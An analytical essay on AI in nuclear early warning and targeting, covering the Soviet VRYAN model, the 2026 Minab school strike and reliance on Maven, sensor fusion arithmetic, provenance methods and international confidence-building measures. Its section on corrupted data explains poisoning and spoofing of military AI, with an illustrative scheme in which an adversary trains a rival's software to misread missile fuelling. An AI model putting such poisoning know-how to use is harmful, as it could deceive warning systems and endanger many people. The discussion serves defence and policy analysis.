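In the early 1980s, the KGB fed tens of thousands of military, economic and political indicators into a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for a sudden nuclear missile attack. The model calculated Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength, and a low score suggested that the United States might be tempted to strike first. From 1981 the KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of preparation for an attack, such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual appeals for blood donors. Moscow treated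 their reports as evidence, but Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues did not expect an attack and reported the signs because Moscow wanted them.

Collecting only alarming reports misleads analysts, as an example with invented figures shows. Officers in 20 cities each watch 50 indicators, and each indicator has a 2 per cent chance of looking unusual in an ordinary week. Headquarters would receive about 20 alarming reports a week while nothing was happening. If the officers also reported the roughly 980 indicators that looked normal, analysts could learn that 20 was the usual number. A machine-learning model trained only on the alarming reports could not learn this, even though every report was genuine.

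It is hard to establish how much VRYAN itself contributed to Soviet fears. A declassified American review concluded that Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking superiority, possibly to strike first, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). In *The 1983 War Scare*, Jones (2013) finds signs of both bluster and real worry in the documents. The model gave leaders who were already afraid a number that seemed to confirm their fear, though it probably did not create that fear.

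### The school in Minab

The February 2026 strike on the school in Minab, Iran, involved an outdated record. In September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of the public information therefore comes from anonymous officials.

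Their accounts agree that the targeting data was outdated. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged a note about them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting, which still classified the site as military. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

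AI's part is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helped the Pentagon choose both targets and weapons. The Minab site's record went into Maven with those of other candidate targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

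Other officials described a different failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". If so, the commanders had the warning that other staff wrongly expected from Maven. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the staff who trusted Maven were working in another, but nobody has confirmed this.

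Accounts also differ on the role of language models in targeting. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in choosing targets. No public evidence shows that a language model picked the school as a target.

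People made the error in the record without AI, several years before the war began. Maven most likely contributed by carrying the record into a strike list within minutes, while some of its users assumed that the software had checked it. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site, though it is uncertain whether such a review would have caught the mistake. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that they have already found some anomalies.

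### Data that somebody has corrupted

Nobody tried to deceive the United States about Minab, but someone might try deception in a crisis between nuclear powers. One method is data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from or works on. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two forms of attack. An attacker can manipulate training data so that the system learns the wrong thing, or can design an input that an already trained system will misidentify with high confidence, which is often called spoofing.

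Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while playing recordings of normal readings to the operators. Wehsener and colleagues cite it as proof that sensitive systems remain vulnerable even when disconnected from outside networks. They also warn that contractors, who are often less secure than the military, give attackers another way in.

An adversary may be able to mislead a rival's software without breaking into it. Suppose the adversary knows that the software learns from satellite images of its missile base. For two years, the adversary parks fuel trucks under yellow covers on days when nothing happens, and the software learns to associate yellow covers with routine maintenance. The adversary then uses the same covers when it fuels its missiles for an attack. An audit of the training data would find nothing to correct, because every image is genuine and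 correctly labelled.

Fabricated speech and pictures can enter the data the same way real ones do. The closest real case is the false audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which spread during the fighting of May 2025. Software that monitors social media might transcribe such a clip and pass on only the words. An analyst might notice an odd accent or unnatural pause in the recording, but not in a transcript. Shanahan also warns that adversaries could use language models to write disinformation aimed at particular warning indicators or at a military's internal communications.

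Fakes also make real data easier to dismiss. Wehsener and colleagues use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage attackers gain when people no longer know which data to believe, and they list paralysis as one possible result. After exposing two forged recordings, a staff may be slow to believe a real one.

### Two alerts, or one alert twice

Staff usually look for confirmation when data is doubtful, and the value of that confirmation depends heavily on its source. Suppose that one suspicious event in 100,000 is a real attack, and that a sensor gives an alert for 99 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of harmless events. Each independent alert then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990. The table shows the results for 100 million suspicious events.

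| | Real attacks | Harmless events | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspicious events | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| One sensor gives an alert | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |
| An independent sensor also gives an alert | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| A second report repeats the first sensor's data | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |

A sensor that detects 99 per cent of attacks can still give alerts that are wrong 99 times in 100, because attacks are so rare. Requiring a second alert removes almost all of these false alarms if it is independent of the first, but none if it only repeats it. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared and radar, to confirm an attack.

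Real sensors usually share some causes of false alarms but not all, and even a small overlap makes agreement between them much weaker evidence of an attack. If a common fault caused 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms and always triggered the second sensor too, two alerts would mean a 47 per cent chance of attack. If it caused 10 per cent of them, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent.

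The result also depends on the starting figure, the share of suspicious events assumed to be attacks. In a war or a serious crisis, that share might be one in 1,000, and a single alert would then mean about a 50 per cent chance of an attack. But the belief that there is a serious crisis also comes from intelligence. A forged speech that persuades a staff to raise its starting figure a hundredfold could affect the result nearly as much as a false alert from a sensor.

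An AI summary can hide that its sources share an origin, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose one satellite reports a launch. The warning centre logs "probable launch, satellite data". An intelligence agency reads the log and writes that "indicators are consistent with a launch". An ally that receives the same satellite feed sends a message that it is "tracking a possible launch". A language model then condenses the three documents into "Three organisations report a launch." A president who treated these as three independent alerts would put the chance of an attack at 99.99 per cent, when it is still about 1 per cent.

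Press reports on Minab also share sources. The Los Angeles Times, The Straits Times and The Decoder all describe the findings about stale data. But The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times, and The Straits Times credits Bloomberg News in wording so close to the Los Angeles Times's that both papers probably carry Bloomberg's reporting. Egypt Independent and The New Arab both repeat CNN's report on the bypassed warnings. A program that counted outlets would find five sources where there are probably two. The early reports in The New York Times, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* drew on separate interviews, but all described the same preliminary military inquiry.

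Software can avoid this mistake if every report carries an identifier for the observation it rests on and the software counts observations instead of documents. The president would then hear that all three reports come from one satellite and that no radar report has arrived yet. Testers can measure how well a model does this by giving it sets of reports with a known common origin. The method fails if even one organisation removes the identifiers, which intelligence agencies often have good reason to do because naming a source can expose it. An agency could instead attach a code that lets the warning centre recognise a repeated source without learning what it is.

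### What each provenance method proves

Several methods keep a record of where data came from, and they build on one another. The simplest is the hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different hash, so if a warning centre computes the same hash as the sender, the file has not changed on the way. A hash alone does not protect against an attacker who replaces both the file and the hash.

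After June 1980, NORAD adopted a cyclic redundancy check, which is similar to a hash but simpler and detects accidental errors in transmission. Where such a check is computed matters as much as how good it is. The faulty chip damaged messages while the equipment was assembling them, so the wrong numbers would have passed a check computed after that point. To catch the fault, the check had to be computed from the data that went into the message.

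Signing moves the starting point back to the sensor:

1. A chip inside the satellite or river gauge holds a secret number, its private key.
2. The sensor takes a reading, adds the time and a running number, and computes a hash of the whole.
3. The chip uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and the sensor sends this along with the reading.
4. The warning centre computes the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures.

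The time and running number prevent an attacker from recording a genuine reading and sending it again later, a trick similar to Stuxnet's. A valid signature proves that the reading was signed with that sensor's key and has not been changed since. If nobody has stolen the key, the reading came from that sensor, but it may still be wrong. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches, and those readings could have carried valid signatures.

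The electronic copy of Hart and Goldwater's inquiry, for example, carries a signature by which the US Government Publishing Office attests that nobody has altered the document since the office released it. Readers can rely on that, but they still have to decide whether the senators were right about the chip.

A custody log records what happens to a reading after it leaves the sensor. Each organisation that handles the data adds an entry with the time, what it received, what it did and what it passed on. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone with a copy of the latest hash can detect whether an old entry was deleted or changed. The log proves the order of the entries and what each handler declared, but not that the declarations were honest. It is still the best tool for tracing several reports back to one satellite.

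Content credentials do a similar job for photographs, video and sound. A camera or editing program that supports them adds a signed record of which device made the file and any later edits, including any use of AI. A valid credential proves only what the signers declared about the file's history, so a photograph of a staged scene can have one. A missing credential proves little, because many cameras don't add them and many websites remove them.

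Intelligence reports use labels to express an analyst's judgement. Under the Admiralty code, common in NATO forces, an analyst rates the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. B2 means that the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true. American analysts state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in that estimate, so a leader can tell a 70 per cent estimate based on solid evidence from one based on a single rumour. These labels are the only method here that addresses whether the information is true, but they record only what an analyst thought. A credibility rating of 1 also depends on the sources being independent, because it means that other sources have confirmed the information.

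Applied to the cases above, signatures would have helped with some failures and been useless against others.

| Case | What a signature check would find | What else staff would need |
|---|---|---|
| Test data in 1979 | No valid key for live data | Separate keys for tests |
| Faulty chip in 1980 | Missile counts with no signed reading behind them | Direct readings from the sensors |
| VRYAN | Nothing wrong | Reports of normal indicators too |
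| Minab | Nothing wrong | The date of the last check, and the analyst's 2019 note |
| Trucks under yellow covers | Nothing wrong | A source the adversary does not know about |
| Fabricated speech | No valid signature, which proves little | A call to the supposed speaker |

Signatures protect against forgery and mixed-up data, but the Minab record would have passed a signature check, and a green tick beside "verified source" might even have made the staff more confident in it. A display should therefore show separately whether the data is authentic, when somebody last checked it against the real world, and how many independent observations support it.

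### What checking costs in minutes

An ordinary computer can check a cryptographic signature in less than a thousandth of a second, so the check adds almost no delay to a missile warning. People take longer, because they have to decide what a failed check means, or what to do when every check succeeds but the report is still hard to believe.

Deciding that data is bad takes much less time than finding out why. In June 1980, crews rejected the false warnings within minutes. NORAD needed three days to reproduce the fault, and after the 1979 alarm its review board needed months. A leader does not need the explanation as long as somebody can quickly establish that the sensors show no missiles.

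The most valuable confirmation comes from ground radar, which can't be hurried because the missiles have to come into view. In Blair's schedule, warning teams have about three minutes for checks before they report their confidence, but ground radars detect the missiles no earlier than minute 10. With the figures used above, a satellite alert alone means a 1 per cent chance of an attack. If the radar also gives an alert, the chance rises to 91 per cent. If the radar detects nothing when it should have, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. Waiting those few minutes for the radar is more useful than any amount of further analysis of the satellite data, but it uses up some of the seven minutes the president has to deliberate.

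Staff need to agree beforehand on how to handle a warning whose signature fails, because the cause may be a forgery, an expired key or a damaged antenna. If the software discarded every such warning, an enemy could suppress real ones by interfering with signatures just before an attack. Showing the warning as unverified is safer, because staff can then look for the same object in another sensor's data. Hart and Goldwater had a related worry, that crews who handled stray data well might not have been able to deal with a real attack that followed it, but they could not settle the question.

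In the meantime, a staff can take reversible precautions. Hart and Goldwater thought sending the bomber crews to their aircraft in 1980 was prudent, since the crews had only minutes to escape a real attack. But precautions can continue after the reason for them has passed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Outside missile warning, there is often more time to verify data than the pace of work suggests. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. If comparing each target's record with a recent satellite image had taken an analyst 15 minutes, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one ten-hour shift. Software could have shortened the work by putting the oldest records first. Some sites would take far longer than the assumed 15 minutes, but recent images clearly showed that the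 building in Minab was a school, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

### Going back to the last trusted data

When staff cannot verify the newest data in time, they can return to the last version they trusted, provided the system has saved its picture of the situation at regular intervals, with the time and sources of each item. If staff come to doubt a source, the software restores the last picture saved before the problem began, adds later data from sources that still look sound, and removes every conclusion that depended on the suspect source. Identifying those conclusions requires a custody log.

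The faster a situation changes, the less useful an old picture of it is. A forecaster who loses a river gauge for half an hour can usually work from its last good reading and the gauges upstream. In the same half hour, a mobile missile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could move 20 kilometres in any direction, which leaves an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres to search. In missile warning, a picture from ten minutes ago may predate the launch, so an empty sky in it doesn't rule out an attack already under way.

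Warning centres therefore need a second live route to the data more than an archive. In 1980 that route was the direct feed from the sensors, and NORAD also switched to a backup computer after the fault recurred on 6 June. An AI fusion system that replaced the direct feed with a single merged picture would remove the fallback that worked in 1980.

Trusted data also needs an expiry date. The Minab record had been in an official database for years, so a staff that rejected new data and reverted to the last approved version would have used that same record. A launcher's position might expire after minutes, and a record of how a building is used after a few months. Once a record expires, the software should stop suggesting the target until a person has looked at a recent image.

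## Confidence-building measures on how the systems operate

A government can fix every fault in its own warning data and still be attacked because a rival did not fix its own. If each of two nuclear powers had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching on a false alarm, the yearly risk of an accidental war would be about 2 in 1,000. A country that made its own system perfect would remove only half of that risk, because the other half depends on software it doesn't own and can't inspect.

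India's safety similarly depended on Pakistan judging an attack correctly in May 2025, when India fired cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

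A state wants its rival's warning system to recognise when no attack is under way, but it has no reason to want the rival to get better at finding the state's submarines. AI makes these two abilities harder to separate because the same image-recognition software can help with both.

### How the Cold War measures worked

Several Cold War agreements reduced the risk of misunderstanding without letting either side inspect the other's equipment. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. A state could compare each announcement with what its own satellites and military attachés observed. The same states added inspections only in 1986, after a decade of practice.

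In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their navies would not simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met every year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or what they carried. It worked because each captain could see whether the other was keeping to it. A second agreement, in 1989, also covered dangerous military activities on land and in the air, including harmful interference with command networks. Su and colleagues suggest both as models for rules on military AI.

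A small calculation shows how a measure that proves nothing can still change what a government does. The table gives invented values that one government places on two ways of running its nuclear command.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| This government keeps people in charge | 10 | 0 |
| This government automates | 7 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the rival keeps people in charge, the government does better to keep people in charge itself when

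10p > 7p + 4(1 − p), which gives p > 4/7, or about 57 per cent

A government that puts the chance at 50 per cent would therefore automate, even though both sides would be better off if neither did. Suppose the rival then declares that it will keep humans in control. Such a declaration is easy to make, so perhaps 90 per cent of sincere governments and 80 per cent of insincere ones would issue one. It would therefore raise the probability that the rival is sincere only from 50 to 53 per cent, too little to change the government's decision. If the rival also invited observers to an exercise, which half of sincere governments might do but only 5 per cent of insincere ones, the probability would exceed 90 per cent.

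The result depends on the values in the table. Reassurance would not help if a state did better by automating whatever its rival did, and it would be unnecessary if a state always did better by keeping people in charge. Launch authority is probably close to the second case, since few leaders want a machine that could start a war without them. But armed forces expect to gain from decision support whether or not their rivals use it, so measures on decision support have a better chance if they concern how carefully states test and check the software than if they try to stop states from using it.

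### Promises that a person will decide

In a study published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Wehsener and colleagues sort the possible measures into four categories: limits on where states use AI, shared standards for safety and responsible use, better communication in a crisis, and education and cooperation. They also arrange the options by how much effort and international agreement each requires. A treaty among the nuclear powers is among the hardest. A remark by an official is among the easiest, such as Shanahan's statement that the United States would not build an AI version of the "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for ordering retaliation if the leadership had been destroyed.

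A declaration of human control is one of the easier measures to adopt. A government states publicly that a person will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, to reassure others that no program can launch them by itself. The declaration reveals almost nothing about the system, which helps explain why so many states have been willing to make one.

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In 2023 the United States put nearly the same sentence into its draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary text it asked other governments to endorse. The sentence was later removed. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned it, fearing that a rule about human control would make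 a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, said in the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under President Trump's second administration.

Governments have also held three summits on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The Seoul document includes a point on human control in nuclear decisions. Four nuclear-armed states endorsed the document: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Kimball thinks the summits have done important work but lack American, Russian and Chinese support.

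The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It was the third failure in a row. But the national reports that the United States and Russia submitted to the conference contain their newest statements on human control, which Kimball quotes. India stated its position at the United Nations in October, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

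| State | Latest public position found | Vote on the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Against |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (joint statement with the United States, 2024) | Abstained |
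| Britain | Human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) | Against |
| France | The same as Britain (2022) | Against |
| India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (2026) | Probably abstained |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the Seoul document (2024) | Probably abstained |
| Israel | None that was clear by October 2025 | Against |
| North Korea | None that was clear by October 2025 | Against |

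Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed human control in some form. In October 2025, Su and colleagues listed Russia and India among the states without a clear official position, so both have taken one since then.

### Votes against a principle that most of them accept

The resolution in the table was the General Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. UN General Assembly records show that six states without nuclear weapons put forward the draft: Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. The final text, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would do this.

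The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. India and Pakistan must have abstained too if RSIS means all nuclear-armed states and not just the five that the NPT recognises.

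These votes are poor evidence that the opponents reject human control, since the United States, Britain and France had already promised it in equally broad terms. They may have objected to other parts of the text. For example, the Assembly reaffirmed that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of nuclear deterrence.

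The United States has become more hostile to UN work on military AI in general. Only Russia and North Korea opposed a broader resolution in a 2024 committee vote, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States supported that resolution but in 2025 voted against its successor, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation argued the successor could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

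That resolution set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Participants considered options from information exchanges to a binding ban on AI in targeting but reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states, all of which had boycotted the meeting, to ensure human control (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*).

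Su and colleagues consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic. Existing forums all have gaps, because the group of five recognised nuclear powers and the NPT both leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Su and colleagues see more promise in bilateral or small-group talks about reducing specific risks.

### What the promise leaves out

Lin's objection to "human in the loop" applies to most of these promises, because software can still supply most of what the human reads. According to Kimball, Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission and help it interpret vast streams of data. This use of AI does not break the American promise, because a president would still decide.

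The promises also differ in scope. China and India refer only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French wording also covers the actions that inform that decision, which should include warning and analysis. But according to Su and colleagues, no state has fully explained which actions must stay under human control. Some promises may also be temporary. Russia's missile forces commander said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", partly because his forces had not yet fully studied the technology.

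Governments could fix much of this by tying the promise to particular tasks. For example, a declaration might state that no missile alert goes to the president until an officer who can see the sensor readings has confirmed it, and that the briefing will identify any conclusion that rests on AI. A rival could not verify either commitment directly, but it would learn what the country was training its officers to do and could look for signs of that in exercises, manuals and budgets. The country's own officers and legislators could also hold their superiors to a public rule.

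Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and how they limit the risks. This would shift the discussion from launch authority to decision support. It would also require states to give foreign experts information that most states have not given their own citizens.

### Limits on particular uses

Some proposals would rule out specific uses of AI. Su and colleagues favour an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as an uncrewed submarine that could carry out a nuclear attack without further orders. States would promise not to deploy them, which would reassure others that no weapon could start a nuclear war after losing contact with its commanders. The promise would reveal little. Su and colleagues do not think any such system is in operation yet, which would make the ban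 easier to accept. Russia might still object because it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

The ban might also have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Otherwise a state could call its drone conventional and load a nuclear warhead later. Covering these vehicles would require states to give up much more, because many armed forces want autonomous vehicles for conventional missions.

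Kimball proposes "firebreaks" inside the command system. Early-warning software would have no physical connection to the equipment that launches weapons, and staff would not use AI to choose nuclear targets before or during a war. The disconnection is easy to make and protects the country that adopts it as well as its rivals. It prevents software from launching a missile directly, but a person could still decide to launch one based on the software's output. The restriction on targeting is more ambitious and less likely to be adopted, since General Cotton and others want to use AI to speed up planning.

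States could also limit what their machines do where the two sides meet. Wehsener and colleagues list promises not to deploy autonomous systems in contested areas, and the other side could observe whether these were kept. At sea, governments could add uncrewed vessels to the existing codes of conduct between navies. Such rules work well for surface ships but badly for the encounters that matter most to nuclear deterrence, because a government can't complain that a drone came too close to its missile submarine without revealing where the submarine was.

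Limits among the nuclear powers would not be enough either. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025, and they want states to agree not to use such weapons against nuclear infrastructure. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was defending itself against invasion, so it had little reason to protect Russia's warning system. But a blinded radar could cause a false alarm that affected many other countries.

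### Shared tests and plain descriptions

In its 2023 work on confidence-building for AI, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) separated risks in the technology, such as failures and hacking, from risks between states, such as miscalculation and escalation. Declarations mostly concern relations between states, while testing standards are meant to make the systems fail less often.

Under a shared standard, engineers from several countries would agree on how to test a system, and each state would then test its own in secret and announce whether it had met the standard. For a launch detector, the test might include space launches, sunlight on clouds and simulated attack data fed in by mistake. The standard might also require retesting after every software update. Technical specialists in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise thought states could agree on such standards without revealing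 sensitive methods.

Many of those specialists worried that countries would skip tests to get AI into service first. A rival would gain some assurance that nobody was doing so, though the announcement alone would not show that the tests took place. A state that followed the standard honestly would still benefit from other countries' experience of how such systems fail. The standard would be much more useful for detection than for advice about an adversary's intentions, because there are no agreed right answers to test such advice against.

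Su and colleagues suggest starting with domestic reviews. In 2022 the United States began a review of how its nuclear forces could fail, and Su and colleagues argue that future reviews of this kind should include failures of AI models. A government could announce that it had held such a review and acted on the results, without publishing them. Other governments would learn only that the review took place, but they might feel some pressure to hold their own.

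In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many AI products are built on. Participants proposed that developers publish "system cards", documents that explain what a model is for, how it was tested and where it fails. They also proposed sharing data sets, test results and information about incidents. Private companies build most of these models, so they could carry out several of the measures themselves.

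A government could write a similar description of its warning system in a page or two. It might list the tasks that AI performs, state whether the software follows written rules or learns from examples, and explain what an officer sees besides the software's output and who can switch it off. India, a nuclear power, published something of the kind in 2003, when it announced that only a political council could authorise nuclear use and that a separate executive council would advise it.

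Describing tasks would also prevent a misunderstanding about the term NC3. According to Su and colleagues, NC3 in China refers mainly to the software in technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and decision-making. Both governments could therefore promise in good faith to keep AI out of NC3 and mean different things.

A detailed description could help an attacker by showing which system feeds which. Governments could leave out locations, suppliers and software versions and still tell a rival whether an alert from a machine passes through a person who has other evidence, which is what the rival most needs to know.

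### Reporting failures and practising together

The United States has already shown what incident reporting might look like. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater published the findings of their inquiry into a false alarm, explaining how a faulty chip had caused it and what NORAD had done in response. Under a regular arrangement, each nuclear power would report such failures to the others after repairing them. The others would learn that the reporting state investigated its mistakes, and could check their own systems for the same fault. They would also learn something about how the reporting state's system was built.

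Voluntary incident reporting can make honest states look worse. If one country reports twelve incidents and its rival reports none, the first may have the worse system or may just be more honest. States could reduce this problem by agreeing on what triggers a report. For instance, they might report every false alarm that led officers to call a conference above a certain level, as four American events did in 1979 and the first half of 1980.

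Wehsener and colleagues suggest borrowing from cybersecurity, where companies share information about newly found flaws through common centres. A centre for AI could pass on a description such as "the model counted repeated reports as independent ones" without naming the military system involved. The closest recent commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France, and ten companies signed in November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the text is about AI in general, not nuclear warning.

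Joint exercises would let officials see how the other side reacts to a machine's advice. The 2023 workshop proposed tabletop exercises and collaborative red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. In one possible design, American and Chinese teams would receive the same alert from a fictional warning system with a planted fault. They would then compare what each team noticed, whom it called and how long it waited. The American team might learn that a step it considered a harmless precaution looked to the Chinese team like preparation for an attack.

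Participants in an exercise would reveal habits as well as opinions, and a government might worry that a rival would learn how quickly its officers act. Retired officials could take part instead of serving ones, but this would make the exercise less realistic. Participants also can't learn how the real system performs by using a fictional one, so exercises are better for correcting mistaken ideas about people than for reassuring anyone about software.

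### Software cannot be counted like missiles

As Lin pointed out, satellites can spot a new missile silo but can't show what a program does. A technician can also replace a program in minutes, so inspectors who examined every line of a warning system's software on Monday could not be sure that the same software was running on Tuesday.

Cryptography offers part of an answer. Wehsener and colleagues mention zero-knowledge reviews, which let one party prove a fact about a program without showing the program. For a launch detector, a review could work as follows:

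1. The state computes a hash of its model together with a secret random number, and publishes the hash. It can no longer swap the model without changing the hash.
2. Both sides agree on a set of test cases, such as sensor readings from a thousand harmless events.
3. The state runs its model on the cases and produces a mathematical proof of the total score.
4. The rival checks that the proof matches the published hash, without seeing the model or its individual answers.

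A valid proof shows that the state has a model with a certain false-alarm rate on those cases, but not that the warning centre uses that model. The proofs also take far more computing than running the model, and the early methods that Wehsener and colleagues cite were for image-recognition networks, which are much smaller than today's language models. Such proofs could one day make a shared testing standard more credible, but they can't replace an inspector inside the warning centre.

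Chips are easier to count than programs, and some participants in the same study wanted governments to license large purchases of computing power and check where processors end up. These measures might reveal who is training very large models, but they would reveal little about nuclear warning systems, because a launch detector needs relatively few chips and the same processors can run a weather forecast.

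Confidence-building has never depended on inspecting the equipment. A naval rule about keeping a certain distance applies whether a sailor or a program is steering, and the other captain can see whether the vessel obeys it. States can also learn from how a rival reacts. When the United States tests a missile as announced and Russian bombers stay on their airfields, American analysts gain some evidence, without seeing any code, that the Russian warning chain handled a real launch correctly. A calm response in peacetime is weaker evidence of how the chain would perform in a crisis.

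Some measures need no verification because a state has its own reasons to keep them. A government that separates its warning software from its launch equipment protects itself from its own mistakes. It would gain little by cheating, so its rivals have more reason to believe it. Promises are hardest to trust without verification when keeping them means giving up a military advantage, as with a promise not to use AI to plan nuclear strikes. Marijan's "assured reliance" is also weakest for promises of this kind.

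### What disclosure gives away

A description of a warning system's weaknesses would be as useful to a rival planning an attack as to one hoping for peace. If a government announced that its detector misses 5 per cent of missiles launched through thick cloud, a rival would learn when to launch. Governments could instead publish only information about false alarms. A statement that no false alarm has reached the president in five years would reassure a rival without showing it how to evade detection.

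Even that figure reveals something about the detector. A detector raises an alert when its score for an event passes a threshold, and a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. A rival that learned that the false-alarm rate was exceptionally low might suspect that the detector was easy to fool. A rough figure for the whole warning chain, including the officers and the radars, would reveal less than an exact one for the software.

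Safety methods are often easier to share than the systems they protect. Su and colleagues point to permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, as an area where nuclear powers have cooperated before. A state can explain how such a lock works without revealing the code. Similarly, it could explain how it trains crews to question an alert, or how it keeps test data out of the live network, without describing its sensors.

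States with small arsenals have more to lose from openness. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly describe how it commands them. North Korea may believe that its rivals' uncertainty helps protect it. These states are more likely to accept measures that require very little of them, such as making a declaration or attending an unofficial exercise, than to complete a detailed questionnaire.

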